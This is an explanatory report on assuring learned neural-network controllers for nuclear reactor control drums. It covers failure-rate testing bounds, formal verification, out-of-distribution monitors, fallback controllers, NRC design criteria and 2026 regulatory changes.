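Suppose the trip fails once in 10,000 demands. At one demand a year, it fails on average once in 10,000 years. A policy that raises demands to ten a year makes the risk ten times as high, or one failure in 1,000 years. A policy that reduces demands to one every two years halves the risk. Operators or a backup shutdown system may still prevent damage after a failed trip, but with more demands the plant relies on them more often.

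The formula assumes that the trip fails independently of whatever caused the demand. That assumption is wrong if a faulty detector can both give the controller a false reading and block the trip. If this happens in one demand out of 1,000, the overall chance of a failed trip rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

A learned policy can also change the kind of demand placed on the trip system. Chu and colleagues explain that a software failure occurs when particular conditions trigger an existing defect, and recurs whenever those conditions do. A trip system that passed its tests on ordinary faults might have a defect that only an unusual combination of readings triggers, and a learned policy might produce that combination repeatedly.

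### How much testing is enough?

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

For failures that occur at a constant rate during operation, the bound is 3 divided by the running time.

| Evidence without a failure | 95% upper bound |
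|---|---|
| 50 runs | 6% per run |
| 500 runs | 0.6% per run |
| 10,000 runs | 3 in 10,000 runs |
| 30,000 runs | 1 in 10,000 runs |
| 1 year of running | 3 failures per year |
| 34 years of running | 1 failure every 11 years |

One failure in 11 years is a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each failure causes a demand and the trip fails once in 10,000 demands, the policy adds about one unprotected demand per 110,000 years. This is a modest target for the policy because the protection system provides most of the safety, but one reactor would still have to run for 34 years without a failure to demonstrate it. Several identical reactors could split those years between them, but a single failure among them would raise the total operating time needed to about 54 years.

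Chu and colleagues ran a test of this size on a digital trip system at Idaho National Laboratory's Advanced Test Reactor. They picked fault combinations from the reactor's risk analysis according to how often each was expected to occur, then varied details such as how fast a valve closes. A plant simulator calculated the resulting temperatures, pressures and flows, and a computer fed them to the trip equipment as simulated sensor readings.

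They recorded no failures in 10,000 trials. Assuming beforehand that every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely, they estimated a mean of 1 in 10,000. The 95% upper bound is three times higher, which is why the table requires 30,000 runs for an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

The clean record also depended on a judgement about what counted as a failure. In the final set of tests, 45 trips came later than the test criterion allowed and 16 came early. Engineers traced the mistimed trips to small inaccuracies in the modules that convert electrical signals, and Chu and colleagues didn't count them as failures. That seems reasonable, but if all 45 late trips had counted, the estimated failure probability would have been about 45 times the goal.

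Simulated hours take little computing time if the simulator is simple. Beja-Battais and colleagues can simulate 48 hours of load following with a learned controller in about 20 seconds, so 34 years would take about a day and a half on one processor core. Simulating the same 34 years on SAM, Argonne's detailed simulator, would take roughly 2,000 years at the speed given earlier.

But a simulated run counts only if the real plant would have behaved the same way. If the simulator misrepresents one real situation in 1,000, the policy might fail in all of those, and the bound becomes

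3/N + 0.001

Beyond a few thousand runs, more simulation hardly lowers it. Chu and colleagues list similar doubts about their own test, including whether the risk analysis covers the right demands, whether the plant model is realistic, and whether the test equipment matches the installed system. They say the effects of such errors are difficult to quantify. Comparing the simulator with plant measurements may therefore be more useful than another million runs.

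The runs must also be independent samples of the conditions that the policy will face. Repeating one power pattern 30,000 times with a policy that always responds identically counts as a single trial. The count applies to one fixed policy, so engineers would have to freeze the network's weights, which stops it learning, and switch off the random actions used in training. If they later retrained it for older fuel, they could rerun the simulated tests, but the new policy would have no operating record and would need years on the plant to build one.

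### Proving properties of the network

Tests check individual cases, whereas formal verification tries to prove a statement about every state in a given range. As an invented example, a very small policy for the Holos-Quad turns the drums outward at 0.4 degrees per second at any power up to 104%. Above that, it reduces the speed by 0.1 degrees per second for each percentage point of power, so the drums stop at 108%. As in the safety filter example, each degree per second of drum speed adds 8 percentage points of power over the next second. An engineer wants to prove that from any power between 100% and 108%, the next reading stays below 110%.

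- A crude bound combines the highest power, 108%, with the fastest command, 0.4 degrees per second. It gives 108 + 8 × 0.4 = 111.2, which proves nothing, because the policy never gives that command at that power.
- The verifier splits the range at 104%. In the lower half, the next reading is at most 104 + 3.2 = 107.2.
- In the upper half, the policy is a straight line, and the next reading is 0.2 × power + 86.4, which is at most 108.

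Both halves stay below 110%, so the statement is true for every power in the range, including untested values. The engineer can also allow for uncertainty in the drums by letting the 8 vary between 6 and 10, and the next reading still can't exceed 108%.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for larger networks. The tool combines the policy, the plant equations and the safety condition into one calculation and bounds the result with straight lines. If the bound is too loose, it splits the range into smaller boxes and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for states that violate the safety condition. A run can end with a proof that there are none, an example of one, or no answer because time ran out.

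The tool can calculate the range of states a plant could reach, or check that a Lyapunov function falls at every step. It can also check the barrier condition behind safety filters, and Li and colleagues show how to include disturbances of limited size. An engineer or a training program must supply the Lyapunov function or barrier first.

Calculating reachable states works best over short periods, because each step slightly overestimates the range of states and the next step starts from that overestimate. If every one-second step made the range 1% too wide, it would be about 20 times too wide after five minutes. A Lyapunov or barrier proof avoids this because it only requires checking a condition over one step from every state in a set. If the condition holds, the plant stays in that set from then on.

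These tools become harder to apply as the number of state variables grows. The introductory examples of Li and colleagues have one or two state variables, and the network in one of them has two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Splitting each of two variables into ten parts gives 100 boxes. The Holos-Quad model has about 13 variables, including six groups of delayed neutrons, so the same division gives 10 trillion boxes. This count is pessimistic, because good straight-line bounds make much of the splitting unnecessary. Still, the reactor model of Beja-Battais and colleagues has 22 state variables, and their controller also receives 30 values of planned turbine power. Some of the variables respond within a second and others over hours, which probably makes tight bounds harder to find.

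A proof about the network alone is easier. In describing one team's tool, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* distinguishes open-loop verification, which concerns only the network's outputs, from closed-loop verification, in which the network controls a moving system. The competition considers open-loop problems, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points to a separate competition report for networks that act as controllers. An open-loop proof could show, for example, that a policy never turns the drums outward when measured power is above 105%. The single-speed Holos-Quad policy is a plausible candidate for such a proof because it has only four inputs.

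None of the reactor studies described so far reports a proof like this for its trained policy. A closed-loop proof would apply only to the plant equations, range of states and disturbances that the engineer included in it.

### Noticing that the plant has left the familiar range

Tests and proofs both cover a limited range of conditions, so a monitor has to detect when the plant leaves that range. The simplest monitor compares each reading with the lowest and highest values from training, but it misses unusual combinations of normal values, such as the new pairings of power and drum angle that arise as fuel ages.

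A stronger monitor predicts the next state from the current state and action, and raises an alarm if the plant does something unlikely. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing the likelihood of each change with that of its reverse would help, and found that it didn't. The simpler forward prediction detected problems sooner and did better on one of the main accuracy measures.

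The paper warns that missed alarms can permit hazardous operation, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the monitor. A monitor that checks once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year, so a false alarm rate of one in a million checks would cause about 32 handovers a year. If one handover in ten led to a trip, the monitor would add about three demands a year.

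Setting an uncertainty threshold requires data from dangerous states as well as normal ones. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a power network controller that calculates its model's uncertainty about each action. Engineers test the controller on data kept out of training and identify the states in which it does much worse than a reference policy. They then set the threshold low enough to catch a chosen share of these states, such as 95%. Control passes to a conventional optimiser whenever uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The 95% applies only to the kinds of state in the test data. Chatzidakis (2026) notes in slides on semi-autonomous control of PUR-1 that a shortage of data from abnormal operation can limit this kind of detection.

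A policy's confidence in its decisions isn't enough to justify letting it control a plant. Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company sells a competing design, argue that a model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions its training didn't cover, and that its estimate of its own reliability can fail in the same conditions as its decisions. Checking the policy against a separate physical model, or a simple rule based on different sensors, would provide better evidence.

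### Handing over to a simple controller

Engineers can run a learned policy under a switch that hands control to a simpler, better understood controller before the plant leaves its safe range. Grosvenor and colleagues trace this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, to work published in 2001. Implementations differ in how they decide when to switch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one that repeatedly calculates which states the system could soon reach and switches if any is unsafe. The method in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) preserves the conventional controller's formal guarantee that the system reaches its goal. A reactor would also need a guarantee that it stays within limits on the way there.

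Beja-Battais and colleagues tested a fallback for a learned controller on a simulated pressurised water reactor. Every minute, a program simulates the learned controller's commands over the next 30 minutes. If the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core would go past its limit, a predictive controller calculates the commands instead. The learned controller was trained by imitation, but the same fallback could protect a reinforcement learning policy.

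| Test | Learned controller alone: 48-hour runs within the limit | With the check and fallback | Commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand patterns like those in training | 94–97% | 99.8–99.9% | 1.6% |
| Demand that reverses at short notice | 10–26% | 98.5–98.7% | 3.1% |

The unfamiliar patterns represent a fairly ordinary event, in which a grid operator cancels a planned change and orders the opposite within half an hour. Without the fallback, these patterns made the learned controllers break the limit in most runs.

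With the fallback, about one run in 70 on unfamiliar patterns still violates an operating limit, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴ violations per hour. These violations are not accidents, but they are about 30 times as frequent as the 10⁻⁵ per hour in the testing example. The predictive controller alone had none, but only because Beja-Battais and colleagues chose test patterns that it could follow within the limit. They also say that the check depends on an accurate simulation and can't guarantee that a safe command will still exist at the next step.

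The switch must act while the fallback controller can still recover the plant. A monitor that takes five seconds to detect that the Holos-Quad drums are turning outward at full speed is too slow, because the protection system will already have acted.

The fallback also has to start from whatever state the policy leaves the plant in. The Holos-Quad policy with eight separate speeds left many drums at one end of their travel, where they have little effect. A PID controller tested only from its own normal positions might do badly from there. Engineers therefore need to test handovers from states the policy reaches, including those where it has failed. They should also keep the PID controller's accumulated error up to date while the policy is in control, because an old value could cause a sudden movement at the handover. After a handover, the policy should stay off until someone has found the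 cause, or control could pass back and forth several times a minute.

### Trials in stages

A trial can begin with the policy running but disconnected from the actuators. Engineers compare its proposed commands with those of the existing controller and check the simulator's predictions against the plant. This can reveal bad inputs and simulator errors at little risk. However, the existing controller keeps correcting the plant, so the comparison can't reveal an oscillation that the policy's commands would cause.

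The next stage could let the policy make a few small movements around steady power, and widen its range only after it has met targets set in advance. The PUR-1 trial by Idaho National Laboratory and its partners similarly began with an ordinary control loop before moving to the learned model. A year's trial without a demand on the safety system only rules out a rate above about three demands a year, so it can't replace the worst-case analysis.

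Remote control adds a communication link that may be slow, interrupted or compromised. Chatzidakis includes network delay, faults and hostile interference in the PUR-1 project's models. The worst-case analysis covers harmful commands from any source, as long as equipment at the plant limits the actuators and nobody can change those limits or the protection system through the link. If the link fails, a local controller should take over without waiting for instructions.

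### When people have to take over

An operator can't stop a fault that reaches the trip limit in two seconds, so the safety case shouldn't assume that one will. Operators can help more with slow problems, such as xenon changes, a drifting sensor or a gradual loss of reserve. But a policy that compensates well can hide those problems. If seven drums make up for a stuck one, the operator may notice nothing until the seven have little movement left. The control room should therefore display the remaining reserve and how much the policy is compensating, as well as the power.

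Montana and colleagues list interpretability among the features that safety-critical controllers may need, partly to help people predict unexpected behaviour and partly because users distrust controllers they don't understand. After years of smooth running, operators could also trust the controller too much. An operator who rarely moves the drums loses practice, and will probably have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely.

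Suppose the policy hands control to the operators once every three years and five crews share the work. Each crew would face a real handover about once in 15 years, so nearly all of its experience would have to come from training. Crews would need regular simulator practice that starts from the difficult states a failing policy leaves behind, as well as periods of manual control on the plant. Engineers could then measure how long crews take to understand the situation and choose a correct action, and rely on crews only for faults that leave more time than that.

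## What do nuclear rules require, and what may AI do in plants today?

A developer with good evidence for a learned policy still has to satisfy a regulator. The main US requirements are in the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which date from 1971. The criteria mostly concern the plant around the controller and are meant to limit the harm a bad command can do. They don't mention neural networks or require a controller to be explainable.

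### The design criteria, applied to a drum policy

The criteria are minimum requirements for water-cooled power plants and guidance for other types, such as the helium-cooled Holos-Quad. Criterion 10 requires the core and its cooling, control and protection systems to keep the fuel within specified limits, such as a minimum DNBR. This applies in normal operation and in any event that engineers expect at least once in the plant's life, such as a turbine trip.

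Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be separate from the control system. The two may share a detector, but if it fails, the remaining equipment must still meet every requirement for a protection system, including the Criterion 21 requirement that no single failure may disable protection.

Suppose a plant has three power detectors and trips when any two read too high. A drum policy uses one of these detectors, and that detector fails and reads low. The policy turns the drums outward to correct an error that doesn't exist, and power rises. The trip now needs both remaining detectors, so one more failure would prevent it. Unless another trip covers the same fault, this design doesn't meet Criterion 24. Adding a fourth detector or giving the policy its own detectors would fix this.

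The criterion also limits connections between the two systems. A policy can read protection signals through an isolated link, but a design that let it change the trip settings would be very hard to justify. Under NRC guidance, most non-power reactors can pose an acceptably small risk without this separation, so an AI experiment on a research reactor such as PUR-1 is a weak precedent for a power plant.

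Under Criterion 25, the protection system must keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of reactivity control, such as an accidental rod withdrawal. One fault in a network that commands all eight drums can turn them all outward, so analysts should treat that as a single malfunction. The same applies when each drum has its own copy of one policy, because identical copies can all respond wrongly to the same false power reading. A policy trained with a heavy penalty for overpower needs the same trip as one trained without it, because the reward does not help meet this criterion.

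Criterion 28 limits how much reactivity the control system can add and how fast, so that a reactivity accident can't badly damage the coolant boundary or make the core hard to cool. For the drums, the motor or gearbox has to limit the rate. The amount depends on where the drums are. If each drum is worth 511 pcm, eight drums at angle θ can still add

2,044 pcm × (1 + cos θ)

by turning fully outward. From 90 degrees that is 2,044 pcm, more than four times beta. From 140 degrees it is 478 pcm, just under beta. If mechanical stops kept the drums beyond 140 degrees whenever the reactor was at power, drum movement alone could not take a critical reactor to prompt critical. But this would leave little reserve for xenon or ageing fuel, so a designer might prefer drums with less absorber.

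Criteria 12 and 26 also matter for some policies. Criterion 12 requires that power oscillations that could push the fuel past its limits be impossible or easy to detect and suppress. For a boiling water reactor, a developer would have to show that the policy can't sustain such an oscillation or that other equipment would stop it. Criterion 26 requires two independent reactivity control systems that work on different principles, and a policy that commanded both systems could undermine their independence.

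### What the 2026 overhaul would change

In July 2026 the NRC proposed the broad revision of its reactor rules that a presidential order had called for the year before. The proposal is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and the NRC's chairman wants a final version to reach the Commission around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes a revision to only one of the criteria above, Criterion 28. Applicants must currently consider particular accidents, including the ejection or dropping of a control rod. The proposal would let them justify a different accident instead. This makes sense for control drums, which turn in place and can't shoot out of the core as a rod can. The natural replacement is an accident in which all the drums turn outward together. However, the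 applicant would make the first choice, and a milder accident, such as one drum turning alone, would understate what a learned policy can do.

Applicants could also depart from any of the criteria by justifying the departure in the application, without requesting a separate exemption. The NRC says this wouldn't change how it reviews the justification. Separating protection from control would therefore remain a requirement, but a developer could propose a different arrangement with less paperwork.

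The proposal includes draft guidance that sorts accidents by how often their initiating events occur. The NRC's independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reviewed it in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). If the upper 95% bound on an event's frequency is at least once in 10,000 reactor-years, the event needs a conservative analysis that relies only on safety-related equipment. For rarer events, analysts may use realistic assumptions and also count on ordinary equipment. By the 3/N rule, a policy would have to run for 30,000 reactor-years without a malfunction before its malfunctions could be treated as rarer events. In practice, they will stay in the stricter group, where analysts probably won't be able to count on a safety filter that isn't safety-related equipment.

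Another change concerns plants that already have a licence. An operator can now replace equipment without prior approval only if the change causes no more than a minimal increase in certain risks. The proposal would allow operators to show this with a calculated risk. According to the ACRS, the change must add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the yearly frequency of core damage. If the trip fails once in 10,000 demands, the limit on added demands is

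5 × 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁴ × chance that a failed trip damages the core)

If every failed trip damaged the core, a learned controller could add at most one trip demand every 200 years, or one every two years if only one failed trip in 100 did. A one-year trial is far too short to show that the controller stays within either limit.

The ACRS supports the overhaul but warns that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally create new weaknesses. In a comment that bears directly on drum control, it says the draft siting guidance is unclear about whether developers must consider a reactivity increase in which the trip fails. The ACRS says this could be much more severe than a loss of cooling in some microreactors.

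### How importance to safety decides the standard

Regulators apply different standards to different equipment. US rules mainly distinguish safety-related equipment, which a plant relies on to shut down and stay cooled in an accident, from the rest. Part 53, a newer, voluntary licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026, makes the plant's risk assessment central to that classification, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*.

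The international standard IEC 61226, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sorts functions into three categories. Category A functions, such as the reactor trip, have the main role in preventing or limiting an accident. Category B functions support category A functions, and category C functions have an indirect role. Automatic power control usually belongs in one of the lower categories or outside the scheme, although countries differ. According to the IAEA, they also disagree on how to class the backup systems that act when a software fault disables the main protection system.

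The category determines which software standard applies. IEC 60880 covers category A, and IEC 62138 covers B and C. IEC 61513 is the higher-level standard for whole systems, from the plant's safety requirements to the equipment that meets them. A developer therefore has a good reason to keep a learned policy out of category A and assign every essential safety function to simpler equipment.

The rules for lower safety classes can have gaps. The 2026 overhaul includes an optional set of quality rules for plants that repeat an earlier design. The ACRS points out that the software requirement for digital control systems covers only safety functions under the conditions the plant is designed for, so it would miss equipment that isn't safety-related but still matters for defence in depth. A learned controller or its safety filter could easily be in that group.

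### What a neural network struggles to supply

IEC 60880 calls for engineers to trace every requirement through the design to the code and a test, and for people independent of the designers to check each stage. Suppose one requirement is that the drums must never turn outward above 105% power. In an ordinary controller, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares power with 105% and to the test that checks it.

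A network with four inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has about 4,500 adjustable numbers, and no single number corresponds to the 105% rule. The developer can trace the rule to a penalty in the reward, but training with that penalty may not produce a policy that obeys the rule. A test or proof can provide useful evidence that the trained policy obeys it, but can't explain why the network has its other behaviours. This matters because these standards also aim to keep out functions that nobody specified.

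Changes cause a similar difficulty. If the limit changes from 105% to 104%, an engineer edits one number in the ordinary controller and repeats the relevant tests. Retraining the network can change all 4,500 numbers and alter behaviour unrelated to the limit, so engineers need to check the whole policy again.

Some requirements are easier to meet because the code that runs a trained network is short, takes nearly the same time at every step and gives the same output for the same inputs, as long as the random actions used in training are turned off. The training program is a harder case because it is arguably a tool that writes the controller, and IEC 60880 has requirements for software tools. An engineer can read the output of an ordinary code generator but would learn very little from reading the 4,500 numbers that training produces.

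The practical solution is to put a simple limiter between the policy and the motors. The limiter can block outward movement above 105%, and engineers can develop it to the stricter standard. The network then has to meet only the requirements that the limiter doesn't cover.

### What regulators have said about AI

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US recommend much the same approach in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance. It sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts:

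| | People can check the output first | The system acts with little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3, such as help with designing safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

A drum policy with full authority belongs in region 4, where either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must cope when it fails. If a conventional system limits the policy's commands to a range that is always safe, the policy arguably moves to region 2. Region 2 still carries risk. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less turbine maintenance, which leads to more turbine trips, then more reactor trips and more demands on the protection system.

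The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also say that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. This is a little too strong for a small network with fixed weights, because repeated tests can bound its failure rate under the tested conditions, but the regulators' practical advice still applies.

The regulators also recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job. Much of the research on learned reactor control covers tasks that a PID controller can often do, so a developer would need to show a benefit that simpler methods can't provide. They expect existing nuclear standards to remain the starting point because they don't think AI-specific standards will be ready soon. Approval in one country won't bind the others.

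Later work has mostly been about other uses of AI or about AI in general, and none of it is a licensing standard for a learned controller. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes a workshop on how the agency's existing rules apply to AI. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) covers the industry broadly. An international project run by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wrote a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). Monitoring is a sensible place to begin because a wrong output doesn't move a control rod.

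### What AI does in plants now

AI in US nuclear plants today mostly handles documents. At Diablo Canyon in California, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric uses Neutron Enterprise, a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, to search millions of pages of technical reports and regulations. The tool is meant to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that the utility called it the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant, and that some lawmakers and experts want guardrails on further uses. Plants also use AI to sort condition reports, which workers file when they notice a fault, but neither kind of tool operates plant controls.

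A search tool can affect safety if it finds the wrong version of a procedure and nobody notices. But a worker has much more time to check the document than an operator would have to stop a control drum.

The industry has been wary of going further. A researcher quoted in Nuclear News' *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) said the industry was not going to let AI "take control" of reactors. A member of the public asked the NRC whether AI might calculate the effect of fuel depletion and withdraw control rods automatically. The agency replied that it was preparing for future applications and pointed to its workshops for signs of what the industry wanted.

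### Plans for more autonomy

Idaho National Laboratory, which led the PUR-1 experiment, is also pursuing more autonomy through its PROMETHEUS project. Microreactor developers want more autonomy too, mainly to spend less on crews. They can now use results from government test reactors more easily, because a rule the NRC finalised in late 2026 lets applicants for commercial licences reuse analyses and test data from Department of Energy and Department of Defense demonstration programmes. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* links the rule to the US Army's Janus programme, which in August awarded up to $2.2 billion to five vendors for microreactors at military sites. The accompanying guidance took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

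The rule doesn't guarantee that the NRC will accept a learned controller that worked in a demonstration. Applicants must identify differences from the demonstration in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Small differences, such as a slightly slower motor or a new drum shape, can matter for a learned policy. If the developer retrains the policy for the commercial plant, the demonstration tested a different controller.

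A demonstration is too short to rule out rare failures, so its data would probably be most useful for checking whether the simulator correctly predicts temperatures, xenon and drum effects.

### The dispute over speed

Supporters of the demonstration rule, including the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the usual licensing route slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC makes a similar case for its larger overhaul, saying that applicants consistently say overly prescriptive rules deter innovation. It estimates that the overhaul would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

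Critics of the demonstration rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York. Opponents argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, because some military data may be classified, and that government projects may accept different levels of risk. The NRC responded that it would still review each application independently and that safety standards would not change.

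An independent review also needs enough experienced reviewers. One NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the agency had lost some of its most senior staff, FedScoop reports. In November the agency narrowed the role of the ACRS, according to The Vanguard USA. These changes matter for learned controllers because the rules contain no ready-made test for them, and a review therefore depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

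The existing criteria are probably less of an obstacle to a learned controller than this dispute suggests, because they allow the controller to fail as long as the rest of the plant can handle the failure. A developer who limits the drums mechanically and keeps an independent trip has already dealt with much of the difficulty. The developer would still need evidence about the policy, and faster licensing wouldn't make that evidence easier to produce.

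Another dispute concerns the use of large language models to generate nuclear licensing documents. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to it in a critique for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. They cite work by the reactor builder Westinghouse and a plan by Idaho National Laboratory to use Microsoft's AI to streamline licensing. Because the critique is about licensing work, it isn't evidence about whether a learned policy can control a reactor safely.

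Developers can reply that much of a licence application is repetitive and that engineers check the drafts. In the regulators' scheme, such drafting falls in region 3, where people have time to check the output but an unnoticed error could affect safety. Checking is harder for a new kind of controller, because older applications contain few comparable examples. A language model asked to summarise Park's study, for example, might well repeat the claim of zero violations, whereas a reviewer who worked through the tracking errors would question it.
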